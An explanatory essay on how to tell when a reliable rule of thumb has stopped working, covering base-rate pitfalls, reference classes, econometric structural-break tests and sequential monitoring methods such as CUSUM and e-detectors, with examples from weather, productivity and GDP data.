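# How to tell when a reliable rule of thumb has stopped working, and whether "technology is net positive" still holds for AI

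## What it means for a rule of thumb to lose its preconditions

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is a simple decision rule that ignores much of the available information. Doctors, investors, employers and weather forecasters all use such rules. Some stay reliable for decades because certain facts about the world hold, often facts that nobody using the rule has ever stated. When those facts stop holding, the rule can fail while its record still looks excellent. Economists, statisticians and psychologists have developed several ways to detect this. AI has now prompted a political dispute over the rule that new technology does more good than harm and governments should therefore allow it by default (the technology rule).

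*Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a security guard at a pillow shop in Topeka, Ohio. Nobody wants to rob a pillow shop. Every so often the guard hears a noise, checks, and finds that it was the wind. Eventually he stops checking. His rule that a noise is the wind is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander complained that the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it and lose nothing.

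Suppose one noise in a thousand at the pillow shop comes from a robber. Before asking the guard about a noise, the owner puts the chance of a robber at 0.1%. The guard says it's the wind, but he would have said so whatever the cause, so the owner should still put the chance at 0.1%. The guard's 99.9% accuracy reflects only how rare robbers are at the shop.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts an 1884 dispute over how to score tornado forecasts. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would appear in each of 18 districts, and 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were right. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. That forecaster would have missed all 51 occasions on which a tornado appeared, whereas Finley predicted 28 of them but also gave 72 false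 warnings. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score the same year, which was the share of tornadoes the forecaster predicted minus the share of quiet periods for which he gave a false warning. Finley scores 0.52 on this measure, and a forecaster who always writes "no tornado" scores zero.

*Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, argues that Alexander's essay undersold the guard. The owner is probably paying mostly for robbers, employees and the insurance company to know that the shop has one, and a guard who ignores the wind will still react to the sound of things breaking. A port that cancels voyages over every vague hint of a hurricane may also do worse than one that never heeds warnings. These points are fair, but anyone who relies on the guard's word about robbers still learns nothing from it.

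The value of 99.9% accuracy also depends on how often the rule is used and how much harm a failure does. A former lifeguard, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, estimated that someone was drowning during roughly one glance in 100,000. A lifeguard who glanced every 30 seconds and was wrong once in a thousand glances would make a mistake about once per eight-hour shift.

Alexander worried most about what such rules do to groups of experts. In another of his stories, a queen asks her vulcanologists whether the volcano is about to erupt. She punishes false alarms and promotes the confident, and after five hundred years all her advisers secretly follow the same rule, that the volcano won't erupt. Anyone who polls them and goes from 99.9% to 99.999% sure has counted one opinion many times. Mowshowitz answered that a sensible listener would notice how closely the experts track the rule and would barely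 update. He may be right, but the queen has a worse problem, because none of her advisers is watching the volcano anymore.

### Preconditions, environments and reference classes

The guard's rule works at a pillow shop but would ruin a jeweller. Whether a rule works depends on its environment, meaning the situations in which people use it and the statistical and causal structure of those situations. A precondition is a fact about the world that must hold for the rule to keep its success rate. At the pillow shop, the precondition is that thieves don't want pillows. The guard could name it if asked, but many people can't name the preconditions of the rules they use.

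Inuit hunters in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, traditionally forecast the weather from clouds, wind, animal behaviour and the look of the stars. Ravens moving about in a blizzard, for instance, meant the storm was nearly over. In the 1990s, experienced forecasters in two communities, Baker Lake and Clyde River, found that their forecasts had begun to fail. According to Scientific American's *Inuit Observations Offer New Tool for Climate Change Research*, climate scientists tried for at least 15 years to confirm such reports and could not. Much of the earlier research had focused on average temperatures and extremes.

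Weatherhead, Gearheard and Barry (2010), in *Changes in weather persistence*, looked instead at persistence, the tendency of an unusually warm day to follow another. Using about 50 years of hourly readings from Baker Lake, they correlated each June afternoon's departure from the seasonal norm with the next afternoon's. The correlation stayed near 0.8 for several decades, then dropped sharply in some years, starting around the time the hunters complained of. This looks very much like the failure of an unstated precondition. A sign in today's sky is a good guide to tomorrow's weather only if weather persists from one day to the next, as it had for generations.

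The evidence for this explanation is mixed. At Clyde River, where people reported the same trouble, the temperature record gave it little support. The forecasters also granted that some traditional skills had weakened since families moved into settlements in the 1950s and 1960s, though they insisted that the weather had changed more than they had.

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes the odds for a new case, and the choice of group can decide the answer. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a puzzle about a rodeo that a thousand people attended but only ten paid for. Ten of the spectators were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred, one of the spectators, is a Canadian and a former Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% if he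 counts as a Scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. Narrowing the group to Canadian Scouts doesn't help, because Alfred is the only one.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are just frequencies.

### Four ways a good record can mislead

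A rule of thumb can stop working because the conditions it depends on have changed. A family may have walked safely across the same lake every March for forty years, but only because the winters were cold. *Widespread loss of safe lake ice access* (2024) notes that the Rideau Canal in Ottawa, the world's largest outdoor skating rink, opened for only about a week in the winter of 2023–2024. *Increased winter drownings in ice-covered regions with warmer winters* (Sharma, Blagrave and colleagues, 2020) used records of more than 4,000 winter drownings from ten countries and found that the rate rose about fivefold as average winter temperatures approached 0°C. This is consistent with people following an outdated rule but doesn't prove it, because the records don't include the victims' reasons and local habits such as ice fishing also matter. Economists use the term "structural break" for a lasting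 change in the relation between the quantities a rule relies on. If the change is in the average level around which a quantity varies, the break is called a location shift.

A rule can also fail when the world hasn't changed, because someone applies it to a case outside the old reference class. A man learns as a boy which white mushrooms in his valley are safe, and eats them for forty years. Then he emigrates to a country where a deadly species looks the same. His forty years of safe meals are evidence only about the mushrooms in his valley. An insurer with thousands of customers can correct this kind of mistake because, as Roth and Tolbert show, when two of its models disagree about a large group, the outcomes in that group will prove at least one of them wrong. Someone judging a single new case has no group outcomes to check against.

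A rule of thumb can also seem reliable through luck. Driving for thirty years without a seat belt and never crashing doesn't show that seat belts are useless, because a crash was possible on every trip. Similarly, Alexander gave the queen's volcano a fixed 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, so it had about a 61% chance of staying quiet for five hundred years. When it finally erupts, its odds are the same as before, and the advisers were wrong about the risk from the start.

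In the remaining case, people's use of the rule causes it to fail. For example, hiring whoever went to the best college works well for the first firm that notices the rule. As more firms adopt it, Mowshowitz argued, the strong graduates get offers elsewhere, and some people start to pursue only the credential, knowing it will get them hired. The degree, which used to indicate ability, now partly indicates that its holder knows how employers choose. Similarly, traders who act on a shared view of a financial market change the market that the view described, which the investor George Soros calls reflexivity.

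These differences matter because only some of the failures show up in past errors. A changed world produces a run of failures, and a signal spoiled by its users usually does too, but in both cases only after a delay. An employer may need years to find out that recent hires are worse than earlier ones. The mushroom picker could study his forty years of meals and find no hint of trouble, because all of them came from the valley. A driver's record likewise contains no sign of a crash that has not happened yet.

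The results after a rule's first failure help show whether the failure was bad luck or the world has changed. David Hendry and Grayham Mizon's *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* points out that a freak result from an unchanged process will probably be followed by ordinary ones. The probability that two independent results in a row both lie at least ten standard deviations from the average is at most one in 10,000, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided its variance is finite. After a location shift, which is a change in the average itself, results that used to be unusual keep coming because they cluster around the new average.

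An article that Hendry co-wrote for the Oxford Martin School uses dice as an example. A fair die lands on six ten times in a row about once in 60 million tries, and the chance of a six on the eleventh throw is still one in six. If a cheat is using a magnet, the sixes continue. Even then, according to the article, a player could take a long time to realise that the odds have changed.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the failures and recording them. Another of Alexander's characters, a doctor, tells every patient to take two aspirin. Over her career she misses two or three serious illnesses and those patients die, but everyone else remembers how reassuring she was. The guard who has stopped checking no longer collects the only evidence that could correct him. The college hires may also hide the evidence themselves. Mowshowitz suspected that many of them look like excellent employees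 because they are good at looking excellent.

### Why a few failures prove little

An easier case is one in which failures do happen and someone counts them. Suppose a rule has long been right 95% of the time, then loses its precondition and is right only 80% of the time. That is a serious loss, since failures are now four times as common. How quickly would a user notice?

It is a bad policy, though a natural reaction, to become suspicious of a rule at its first failure. If a healthy rule is right 95% of the time and the decisions are independent, its chance of getting through 20 of them without a mistake is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So a run of 20 decisions contains at least one failure about 64% of the time even when nothing is wrong with the rule.

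Two failures in 20 uses aren't enough to show whether a rule of thumb has become less reliable. A rule that is right 95% of the time fails exactly twice in 20 uses about 19% of the time, and a rule that has dropped to 80% does so about 14% of the time, so two failures slightly favour the view that the rule is fine. Three failures favour the view that it has dropped to 80%, because that count has a probability of about 21% at 80% reliability and only about 6% at 95%.

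A user might therefore treat three or more failures in 20 decisions as a signal that the rule has stopped working. When nothing has changed, this policy gives a false alarm in about 7.5% of runs of 20. It also misses the fall to 80% about 21% of the time. Waiting for a fourth failure cuts the false alarms to 1.6% but raises the misses to 41%. No threshold makes both error rates small with only 20 decisions, and real cases are harder because the user doesn't know when the change happened or how large it was. More decisions help, but how many the user needs depends on the method.

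Researchers have taken four approaches to the problem of a rule that may have stopped working. Econometricians test past data for a structural break by checking whether two success rates, one before some date and one after it, fit the record clearly better than a single rate. Engineers in industrial quality control monitor each new result and raise an alarm when failures accumulate faster than chance would explain. Hendry and other forecasters build forecasts that adapt automatically, so they recover soon after a break even if nobody has yet proved that there was one. Psychologists who study ecological rationality, the view that a rule is rational to the extent that it fits its environment, check whether the environment still suits the rule. This check can warn people before the rule first fails.

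## Testing past data for a break

People readily see breaks in data, whether or not they exist. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is about an 80% chance of six or more identical results in a row, yet a gambler who has just watched six heads in a row will probably suspect the coin. Experts can be almost as quick to see a break. Van Norden (2010) recounts in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* that most economists debating whether US productivity growth sped up in the 1990s compared five-year averages or smoothed the series, and then judged by eye. Robert Gordon, a leading participant, wrote in 1998 that growth had not accelerated significantly, but by 2003 he had found two accelerations. Two discussants complained that Gordon's 73-page paper included no analysis of how uncertain its estimates were.

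The best argument for letting a formal test decide is that it limits how often an analyst sees a break that isn't there. Suppose an analyst decides in advance to declare a break only on evidence that would turn up less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The analyst will then be wrong in about one stable case out of twenty. Judging by eye sets no such limit. Other people can also rerun the test and see whether they get the same answer.

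### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. It applies to a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others using fixed coefficients. The analyst picks a date on which the coefficients may have changed, fits one equation to the whole record, and fits separate equations to the data before and after that date. The two equations together always fit at least as well as the single one, because they have twice as many coefficients. The analyst then tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

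Let S be the sum of the squared errors of the single equation, and S₁ and S₂ the sums for the two separate ones. With n observations and k coefficients in each equation, the statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

The first bracket is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the second is the scatter that remains.

For example, a rule of thumb might fail 3 times in its first 60 uses and 8 times in the next 40. The "equation" here is just an average failure rate, so k is 1. Counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, the squared errors add up to 9.79 around a single rate of 11%, and to 9.25 around separate rates of 5% and 20%. F is therefore 0.54 divided by 9.25/98, or about 5.7. If the failure rate had never changed, F would exceed 3.9 only about 5% of the time, so the test rejects a constant failure rate at the 5% level.

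This formula assumes equal scatter on both sides of the date, but a 20% failure rate produces more scatter than a 5% one. The econometrician Bruce Hansen, in his lecture *Structural Breaks* (2012), recommends the Wald statistic instead, which compares the two estimates directly and measures the scatter on each side separately. For the rule of thumb, the statistic is about 4.6, against a threshold of 3.8, so the test still rejects stability, but by a smaller margin.

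Testing for a break at a known date makes sense when the reason to suspect that date comes from outside the data. In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, Boldea and Hall (2025) mention a study of whether the US Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen. Even then they advise caution, because a significant result may reflect a change at some other date. If the Fed had changed its behaviour halfway through one chairman's term, the periods before and after the handover would differ too.

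### Choosing the date after looking at the data

Now suppose nobody had any reason to suspect the 60th use beforehand. The user scanned the record, noticed that failures seemed to bunch up after that point, and tested it. F is still 5.7, but the threshold of 3.9 no longer applies, because the user searched for the point where the two sides differ most. Every record has such a point, even if the process behind it is stable.

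A break date taken from history isn't necessarily independent of the data. Hansen (1992) gave the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists "know" slowed output in many countries because they saw output slow afterwards. Anyone who picks 1974 for that reason has used the data to choose the date, and can't then test it as if they had chosen it independently.

In 1960, Richard Quandt suggested computing the statistic for every possible break date and taking the largest. Few people used the idea for about thirty years because nobody had worked out how large that maximum would normally be if there were no break. Andrews (1993) gave a general answer in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, and the method is now called the Quandt-Andrews test.

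The thresholds are much higher when the break date is found by searching. With one coefficient, the 5% threshold for the Wald statistic rises from 3.8 to about 8.7. With seven coefficients, the 1% threshold rises from 18.5 to 26.7. So if the rule of thumb's statistic peaks at the 60th use, at a value between the two thresholds, the evidence for a break is significant only if the user named that date beforehand, even though the 100 results are the same either way. A reader who sees only the published result can't tell which threshold was the right one. That is a good reason to treat the date as unknown by default, as Boldea and Hall say most researchers now do.

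A rejection doesn't prove that the change was sudden, either. The test also tends to reject when a relation drifts slowly.

### Several breaks

A rule can stop working and later recover. A test for a single break may miss this, because any split of the record leaves at least one side with both good and bad years. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that single-break tests have trouble detecting breaks when the first and third periods are alike.

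The standard remedy is a procedure that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998. It looks for the set of break dates that minimizes the total squared error. There are about 2.5 billion ways to place five breaks in 200 quarters of data, but a computer doesn't have to test each one. It can calculate the error once for each of the 20,100 unbroken stretches in the data, then use those results to find the best combination efficiently.

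The analyst first tests "no breaks" against "one or more breaks", up to a limit that is usually five. If the test rejects "no breaks", the analyst finds the single break that best fits the data and searches the periods before and after it for another. If the evidence for a second break is strong enough, the analyst searches for a third, and so on until a search finds no further break. Casini and Perron advise against skipping the first test and adding breaks one at a time, because that often stops too early. If a rule failed and then recovered, for example, the first search might find no break at all. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% threshold for each test when the limit is five, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in the whole procedure to at most 5%.

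Kim, Qu and Perron (2026), in *sysbreak*, applied a version of this procedure to US output, house prices and interest rates from 1960 to 2009. The first test gave 56.3, above the threshold of 31.3, so there was at least one break. The test for a second break gave 24.0, below the threshold of 32.3, so they stopped at one. They dated it to the end of 1982, with a 95% interval from the end of 1980 to the end of 1984. When they let only the effects of past house prices change, the date moved to early 1985 and the interval widened to ten years.

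### Hansen's US GDP example

Hansen's 2012 lecture shows how much the result of a break test can depend on the method. Hansen took a seven-coefficient equation that forecasts US GDP growth and used quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 to compute the Wald statistic for a break at each date in the middle 70% of the record. The largest value was 27.

If Hansen had named the date in advance, the probability of a value that high in a stable world would be about 1 in 3,000. Under Andrews's theory, which accounts for the search for a date, the probability (the p-value) is 0.008, or 1 in 125. Many economists would have stopped there and reported a break.

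But Andrews's theory describes what happens as the record becomes very long, and it assumes that the inputs to the equation have been stable. Hansen therefore ran a bootstrap, which is a simulation built from the data. It kept the inputs as they were and replaced each quarter's growth with random noise, scaled to the size of the equation's actual error in that quarter, so the artificial records contain no break in the relation. Hansen's method is to create at least 1,000 of these records, search each for its largest statistic, and count how many match or exceed the real one. The resulting p-value was 0.106, which means that a search through data with no break would find evidence this strong about one time in nine.

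Gupta and Seo (2025), in *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models*, simulated stable data and ran the standard test, set to give false alarms 5% of the time. It gave them up to 43% of the time when the equation had many coefficients and the record had 250 observations. Their corrected test still gave false alarms 10 to 13% of the time at that length. They then tested US GDP growth from 1949 to 2019. The standard test gave p-values of 7.2% and 4.1%, depending on how many past quarters the equation used, and the corrected test gave 40.4% and 22.4%. Boldea and Hall now advise researchers to always bootstrap, even when a published table of thresholds is available.

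Some breaks remain significant under the stricter treatment. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, tested US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing and reported a break with a p-value of 0.0016. Van Norden later checked the result by simulation and got 0.0097, which is weaker but still strong evidence of a break.

The GDP data contain a break of this kind too, in the size of the growth equation's errors rather than in the equation itself. Hansen also tested for a shift in the average squared error, and the statistic was 15.96 against a 1% threshold of 12.16. Its p-value was 0.002 by the standard theory and 0.000, to three decimals, by bootstrap. The variance of the errors had fallen from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983, at the start of the calm period that economists call the Great Moderation. A forecaster who missed this could still have predicted growth about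 as well as before, but with error margins some 70% too wide.

### How uncertain the date is

Once a test has found a break, people may want to know when it happened so they can discard the earlier data or work out the cause. The estimated date is the one that gives the best fit to the data, and it can be far from the true date.

In 1997, Bai worked out a margin of error for the estimated date of a break. For a shift in an average, the 90% margin on each side is about 7.7 observations times the variance of the noise, divided by the square of the shift. The margin is about eight observations for a shift as large as the noise's standard deviation, and about 31 for a shift half that size. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller later showed that Bai's intervals contain the true date less often than they should when the break is small or moderate. They proposed testing every possible date and keeping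 those the data don't rule out. According to Casini and Perron, this method has the most accurate coverage, but its intervals can stretch across the whole record even when the break is very large.

Using Bai's method, Hansen reported a nine-month 90% interval for when GDP variance fell, from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983. Elliott and Müller's method gave an interval of about thirteen years, from the end of 1980 to the end of 1993.

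The narrow interval looks like a mistake. Hansen gives standard errors of 2.3 and 1.0 for the two variances, and with those figures Bai's formula gives a margin of about five years on each side, rather than the one quarter stated in the lecture. If so, the two methods disagree much less than they seem to, and the wide interval is closer to the truth. The evidence that the variance changed is about as strong as evidence for a break gets, but the change could have happened at almost any time in a decade. Many policies and technologies therefore fit the timing as possible causes of the Great Moderation.

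The growth equation gave a less clear result. Its best estimate of the break date was the end of 1980, but Elliott and Müller's confidence interval ran from 1981 to 2011, a thirty-year span that excludes that estimate. Hansen thought the evidence was consistent with a weak break or no break.

A test can also find a break without showing what caused it. In the 1992 paper, Hansen pointed out that coefficients can seem to shift because the equation leaves out an important variable, in which case the remedy is a better equation. Many analysts instead let the coefficients change at the break and otherwise keep the same equation. Hansen asked how anyone can rule out more such events in the future if events can shift the coefficients arbitrarily. Anyone who finds that a rule of thumb changed in 1983 should ask the same question before trusting the new version.

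### Breaks near the end of the data

The usual tests can't place a break in the last few years of a record, which are the years someone deciding whether to keep using a rule mostly cares about. By convention, analysts consider only dates in the middle 70% of the record. In Hansen's GDP data, that excludes nearly eight years at each end. With data up to 2011, the last candidate date was in early 2004, so the test could not have dated a break to the 2008 financial crisis.

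Trimming is needed because a cut five quarters before the end, for example, leaves the second equation only five points, and it will fit whatever noise they contain. Searching through many such cuts is likely to produce a large statistic somewhere. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) states that without some trimming, the statistic grows without limit as the record gets longer, which makes the test invalid. Van Norden simulated 652 months of productivity data with no break and ran a test meant to give 5% false alarms. It gave 5.9% with 15% trimmed from each end, and 8.6% with only 5% trimmed.

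Testing a shorter, more recent record doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how many observations come after the break. When van Norden cut the record to ten years and trimmed 20%, leaving 24 months at each end, the false alarm rate was about 9%.

Andrews (2003), in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, proposed a test that works even if the suspect period contains a single observation. Chow had also proposed a test for short final periods, but it is valid only if the errors follow a bell curve. Andrews's test instead compares the suspect period with the earlier record. To check the last 12 quarters, an analyst measures how badly the equation fits them, then does the same for every earlier run of 12 quarters. The p-value is the share of those earlier runs that fit at least as badly. If fewer than 5% did, something has probably changed.

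Hansen tried this on the last three years of the GDP data, using two versions of the test and forecasts from one to eight quarters ahead. Only one of the sixteen p-values was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. Hansen concluded that there was no sign of recent instability, even though those three years came straight after the financial crisis. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (2022) describes how other researchers have adapted the test to look for asset bubbles that are still growing when the data end.

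Andrews's test compares the size of errors, so it can signal a break in a more turbulent period when the relation is intact, and miss a real break in a calmer one. It also assumes that the start of the suspect period is known. A longer history before the break doesn't make detection certain, because the number of observations after it stays small. McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, notes this limitation but adds that such tests can still detect breaks reasonably often in simulations. Boldea and Hall agree that the Bai-Perron procedure is poorly suited to breaks near the edge of the data. They point to two newer alternatives, the adaptive lasso and mixed-integer programming, which fit many possible breaks at once and penalise the unnecessary ones.

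### How revised data changed the verdict in Canada

All of these tests treat the data as final, but official statistics change after publication. Van Norden collected the figures for Canadian output per worker as they stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009 and ran Andrews's end-of-sample test on every version, for every break date in the last 15% of the record. Productivity growth had become steadier after 1987, so van Norden first rescaled the data to keep the change in volatility from distorting the results. The revisions were large. Their standard deviation was about 0.8 percentage points, roughly equal to the average four-quarter growth rate when first published.

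Strong evidence of a break in the first half of 1999 lasted until May 2002, when a major revision of GDP eliminated it. More evidence appeared in 2006 but disappeared within a year. Most of the apparent breaks turned up during recessions, when a temporary slump is easy to mistake for a lower trend.

Van Norden repeated the exercise using the 2009 figures throughout, to separate the effect of the revisions from the effect of extra observations. Two apparent breaks, one found in 2001 and one in late 2006, appeared only in the early data. More often, especially in the 1990s, the revised figures contained strong evidence of changes that the original figures had not shown. Even without revisions, the results kept changing, because a few more quarters of data could make a break look much less likely.

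Running hundreds of tests also makes some false alarms inevitable, which monitoring methods address. When van Norden used a version of the test that accounts for the search over dates, only two periods gave significant evidence of a break, the start of 2001 and the end of 2008. Van Norden concluded that Canadian productivity growth probably slowed around 1997, and perhaps again in 2008, but warned policymakers to treat any such claim with extreme caution.

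American data posed a similar problem. James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model that estimates the probability that US productivity is in a slow-growth period. In September 2006, its estimate for the first quarter of that year was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for the same quarter was well over 95%, and in March 2010 it was below 60%.

Van Norden also simulated how long a test would take to detect a real change. If trend growth doubled from 1.4% to 2.8% a year, the test would have an even chance of detecting it after about six quarters. For a rise to 2.1%, which would still matter a great deal for pensions and public debt, that would take about five years. Central banks set interest rates partly on estimates of trend growth, so they would have to act on a guess for years before a test was likely to confirm the change.

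## Monitoring a rule as new results arrive

A 5% test gives false alarms 5% of the time only if the analyst runs it once, on a completed record. Someone who relies on a rule of thumb keeps getting new results, and any of them could be the first sign that the rule has stopped working. If they reran the test every month, using only that month's data, the chance of at least one false alarm would reach 46% after a year and 95% after five years.

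In practice each test also reuses the old results, which slows the false alarms but doesn't stop them. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) pointed out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an analyst who keeps rerunning a standard test is certain to report a break eventually, even if nothing changes. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far sums of random errors get from zero. The standard deviation of a sum of n errors grows with √n, and a 5% test reports a break when the sum is more than about two standard deviations from zero. According to the theorem, the sum repeatedly reaches about √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations from zero. That number grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so the sum will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

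Chu and colleagues corrected for this by making the threshold rise over time. The analyst starts with a period when the relation was stable, then keeps a running sum of the errors in new forecasts. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, describe how to set the threshold by simulation so that a stable process has only a 5% chance of ever crossing it, however long the monitoring lasts. A break after ten good years is harder to detect than a break after one, because the threshold is higher by then and the running sum still includes ten years of ordinary errors. Another version of the test tracks the estimated coefficients instead of the errors.

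### Page's CUSUM

Industrial quality control took a different approach. If a factory runs for long enough, some false alarms are tolerable, provided they are rare. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed measuring their rarity by the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. He also proposed a monitoring method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which works as follows:

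1. Divide the probability of the latest result if the rule has deteriorated by its probability if the rule is healthy, and take the natural logarithm. This is the log-likelihood ratio.
2. Add it to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Sound the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

The rule from earlier was right 95% of the time and may have dropped to 80%. A failure has a probability of 20% if the rule has deteriorated and 5% if it hasn't, so each failure adds ln(20/5), or 1.39, to the total. Each success adds ln(80/95), or −0.17. With a threshold of 6.9, five failures in a row trigger the alarm, as do six failures in 14 decisions. About eight successes cancel one failure, so the total tends to rise only if more than about one decision in nine fails.

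The reset to zero is essential. Without it, a rule with 500 straight successes would have a total of −86, and the total would still be below zero after 60 failures in a row. With the reset, a long run of successes can't offset later failures. This is right for a rule whose preconditions may no longer hold, because the old successes are evidence about the old conditions.

### How long detection takes

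A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that a threshold of b guarantees an average run length above e^b, so a threshold of 6.9 guarantees an average of at least about 1,000 decisions before a false alarm. The true average is often much higher, and in this example it is about 18,000. A threshold of 4.1, which three failures in a row will reach, already gives an average slightly over 1,000.

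In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast any monitoring method could be. His measure was the worst-case detection delay, the average number of observations between a change and the alarm when the change comes at the least convenient moment. For CUSUM that is when the total is at zero. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of Lorden's work, the delay is at least about

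ln(average run length) ÷ D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old. In words, D is the average amount of evidence that each result provides for the change once the change has happened. After a fall to 80%, one decision in five adds 1.39 to the total and the other four each subtract 0.17, so D is about 0.14 per decision. For an average run length of 1,000, the bound is 6.9/0.14, or about 49 decisions. For a fall from 99% to 95%, D is only 0.041 and the bound is about 167.

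These figures are rough guides, because the formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, so CUSUM's actual performance gives the true limit. With the threshold set for a run length of about 1,000, CUSUM takes fewer than 30 decisions on average to detect the fall from 95% to 80%, and about 60 to detect the fall from 99% to 95%. The formula overestimates both delays, the second by a factor of almost three. As it predicts, though, the second fall takes longer to detect, even though failures become five times as common rather than four, because they are still so scarce.

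An employer who hires ten people a year by a rule of thumb, and needs two years to judge each hire, would therefore take about five years to detect a fall in the rule's reliability from 95% to 80%. By then, the employer would have hired nearly fifty people using the bad rule. Detecting a fall from 99% to 95% would take about eight years. If someone uses a rule only once a year, detecting either fall could take longer than a career, and a rule about major new technologies has even fewer cases. Monitoring works best for rules that people use daily and whose results come back quickly.

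Tolerating more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the run length. By Lorden's formula, cutting the average run length from 1,000 to 100 makes false alarms ten times as common but shortens the delay only from 49 decisions to 33. Someone who needs to avoid false alarms can therefore make them ten times rarer while adding only about 16 decisions to the delay.

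CUSUM also requires the user to choose in advance what failure rate to test for. Suppose the user sets it up to detect a fall in the rule's success rate to 80%, with the threshold at 4.1, but the rate falls only to 90%. Failures have doubled, but the total still tends to drift back towards zero because fewer than one in nine decisions fail. The alarm then takes about 120 decisions on average, and comes only when failures happen to cluster. Wang and Xie describe several remedies, such as running a few CUSUMs side by side for different sizes of change, or estimating the new failure rate from recent results. These are useful, but all of them still require a model of how the results behave.

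### E-detectors

Real decisions are often not independent, and their odds of success vary from one to the next. In *E-detectors* (2023), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced a monitoring method that can handle both problems. It is easiest to understand as gambling.

Suppose a gambler believes the rule has deteriorated. Before each decision, the gambler adds one dollar and bets all the money on the next result. A failure multiplies the money by 4, and a success shrinks it to 84%. (The logarithms of these numbers are CUSUM's 1.39 and −0.17.) If the rule still fails 5% of the time, the bets are exactly fair. The gambler can get lucky for a while, but on average will have no more money than they put in.

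The gambler's total is an example of an e-detector, which is a quantity that never goes below zero and whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations so far. This bound must hold whenever someone decides to stop and look. Suppose the user declares a change when the gambler's total reaches $1,000. If nothing has changed, the gambler must on average have put in at least $1,000 by then, at a dollar per decision, so the average run length is at least 1,000 decisions.

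This argument requires only that the chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 5% while the rule is healthy. The decisions don't have to be independent. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes other ways to count the money. The user can treat each dollar as a separate game and either add up the winnings or watch only the most successful game, which gives a version of CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when both versions use the same threshold, because it always raises the alarm at least as early.

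They tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that did badly in the 2010–11 season, to detect when the team's average margin (its points minus its opponents') had risen from −1 or worse to above +1. Margins vary a great deal and don't follow a convenient distribution, so the researchers assumed only that no game would end with a margin of more than 80 points. They set the e-detector to average at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, before a false alarm. It raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team in 2014.

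A monitor can have a long average run length and still often give false alarms early on. If a monitor flips a coin and sounds the alarm at the first decision on heads and at the 1,999th on tails, its average run length is 1,000, but half its users will get a false alarm immediately. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proved that e-detectors can't behave like this. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability of a false alarm within the first 50 decisions is at most 50/1,000, or 5%, and a similar limit applies if the user decides when to stop monitoring as the results come in.

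More surprisingly, the converse also holds. Any alarm rule that satisfies this limit for every possible stopping point is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold, so someone who wants this protection loses nothing by considering only e-detectors. Methods that control only the average run length correspond to a looser class, which Ramdas calls weak e-detectors. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to build a good e-detector for a given problem, because the one in its proof just jumps to the threshold when the original rule sounds its alarm.

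Weaker assumptions can also slow detection. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026), Ram and Ramdas extended Lorden's bound to cases where the healthy behaviour is only partly known. The bound then uses the smallest D between the new behaviour and any possible healthy behaviour. If the user knows only that a healthy rule is right at least 90% of the time, the bound for detecting a fall to 80% rises from 49 decisions to about 156. Good records from a rule's healthy years are therefore valuable because they help establish its normal behaviour, even though CUSUM doesn't count them in the rule's favour.

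### Inflation forecasts

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied a related betting method to inflation forecasts. They used nine models to forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, from one to twelve months ahead. Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of outcomes, and they tested whether those probabilities matched what happened, a property called calibration. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time is overconfident, even if the central forecasts are good.

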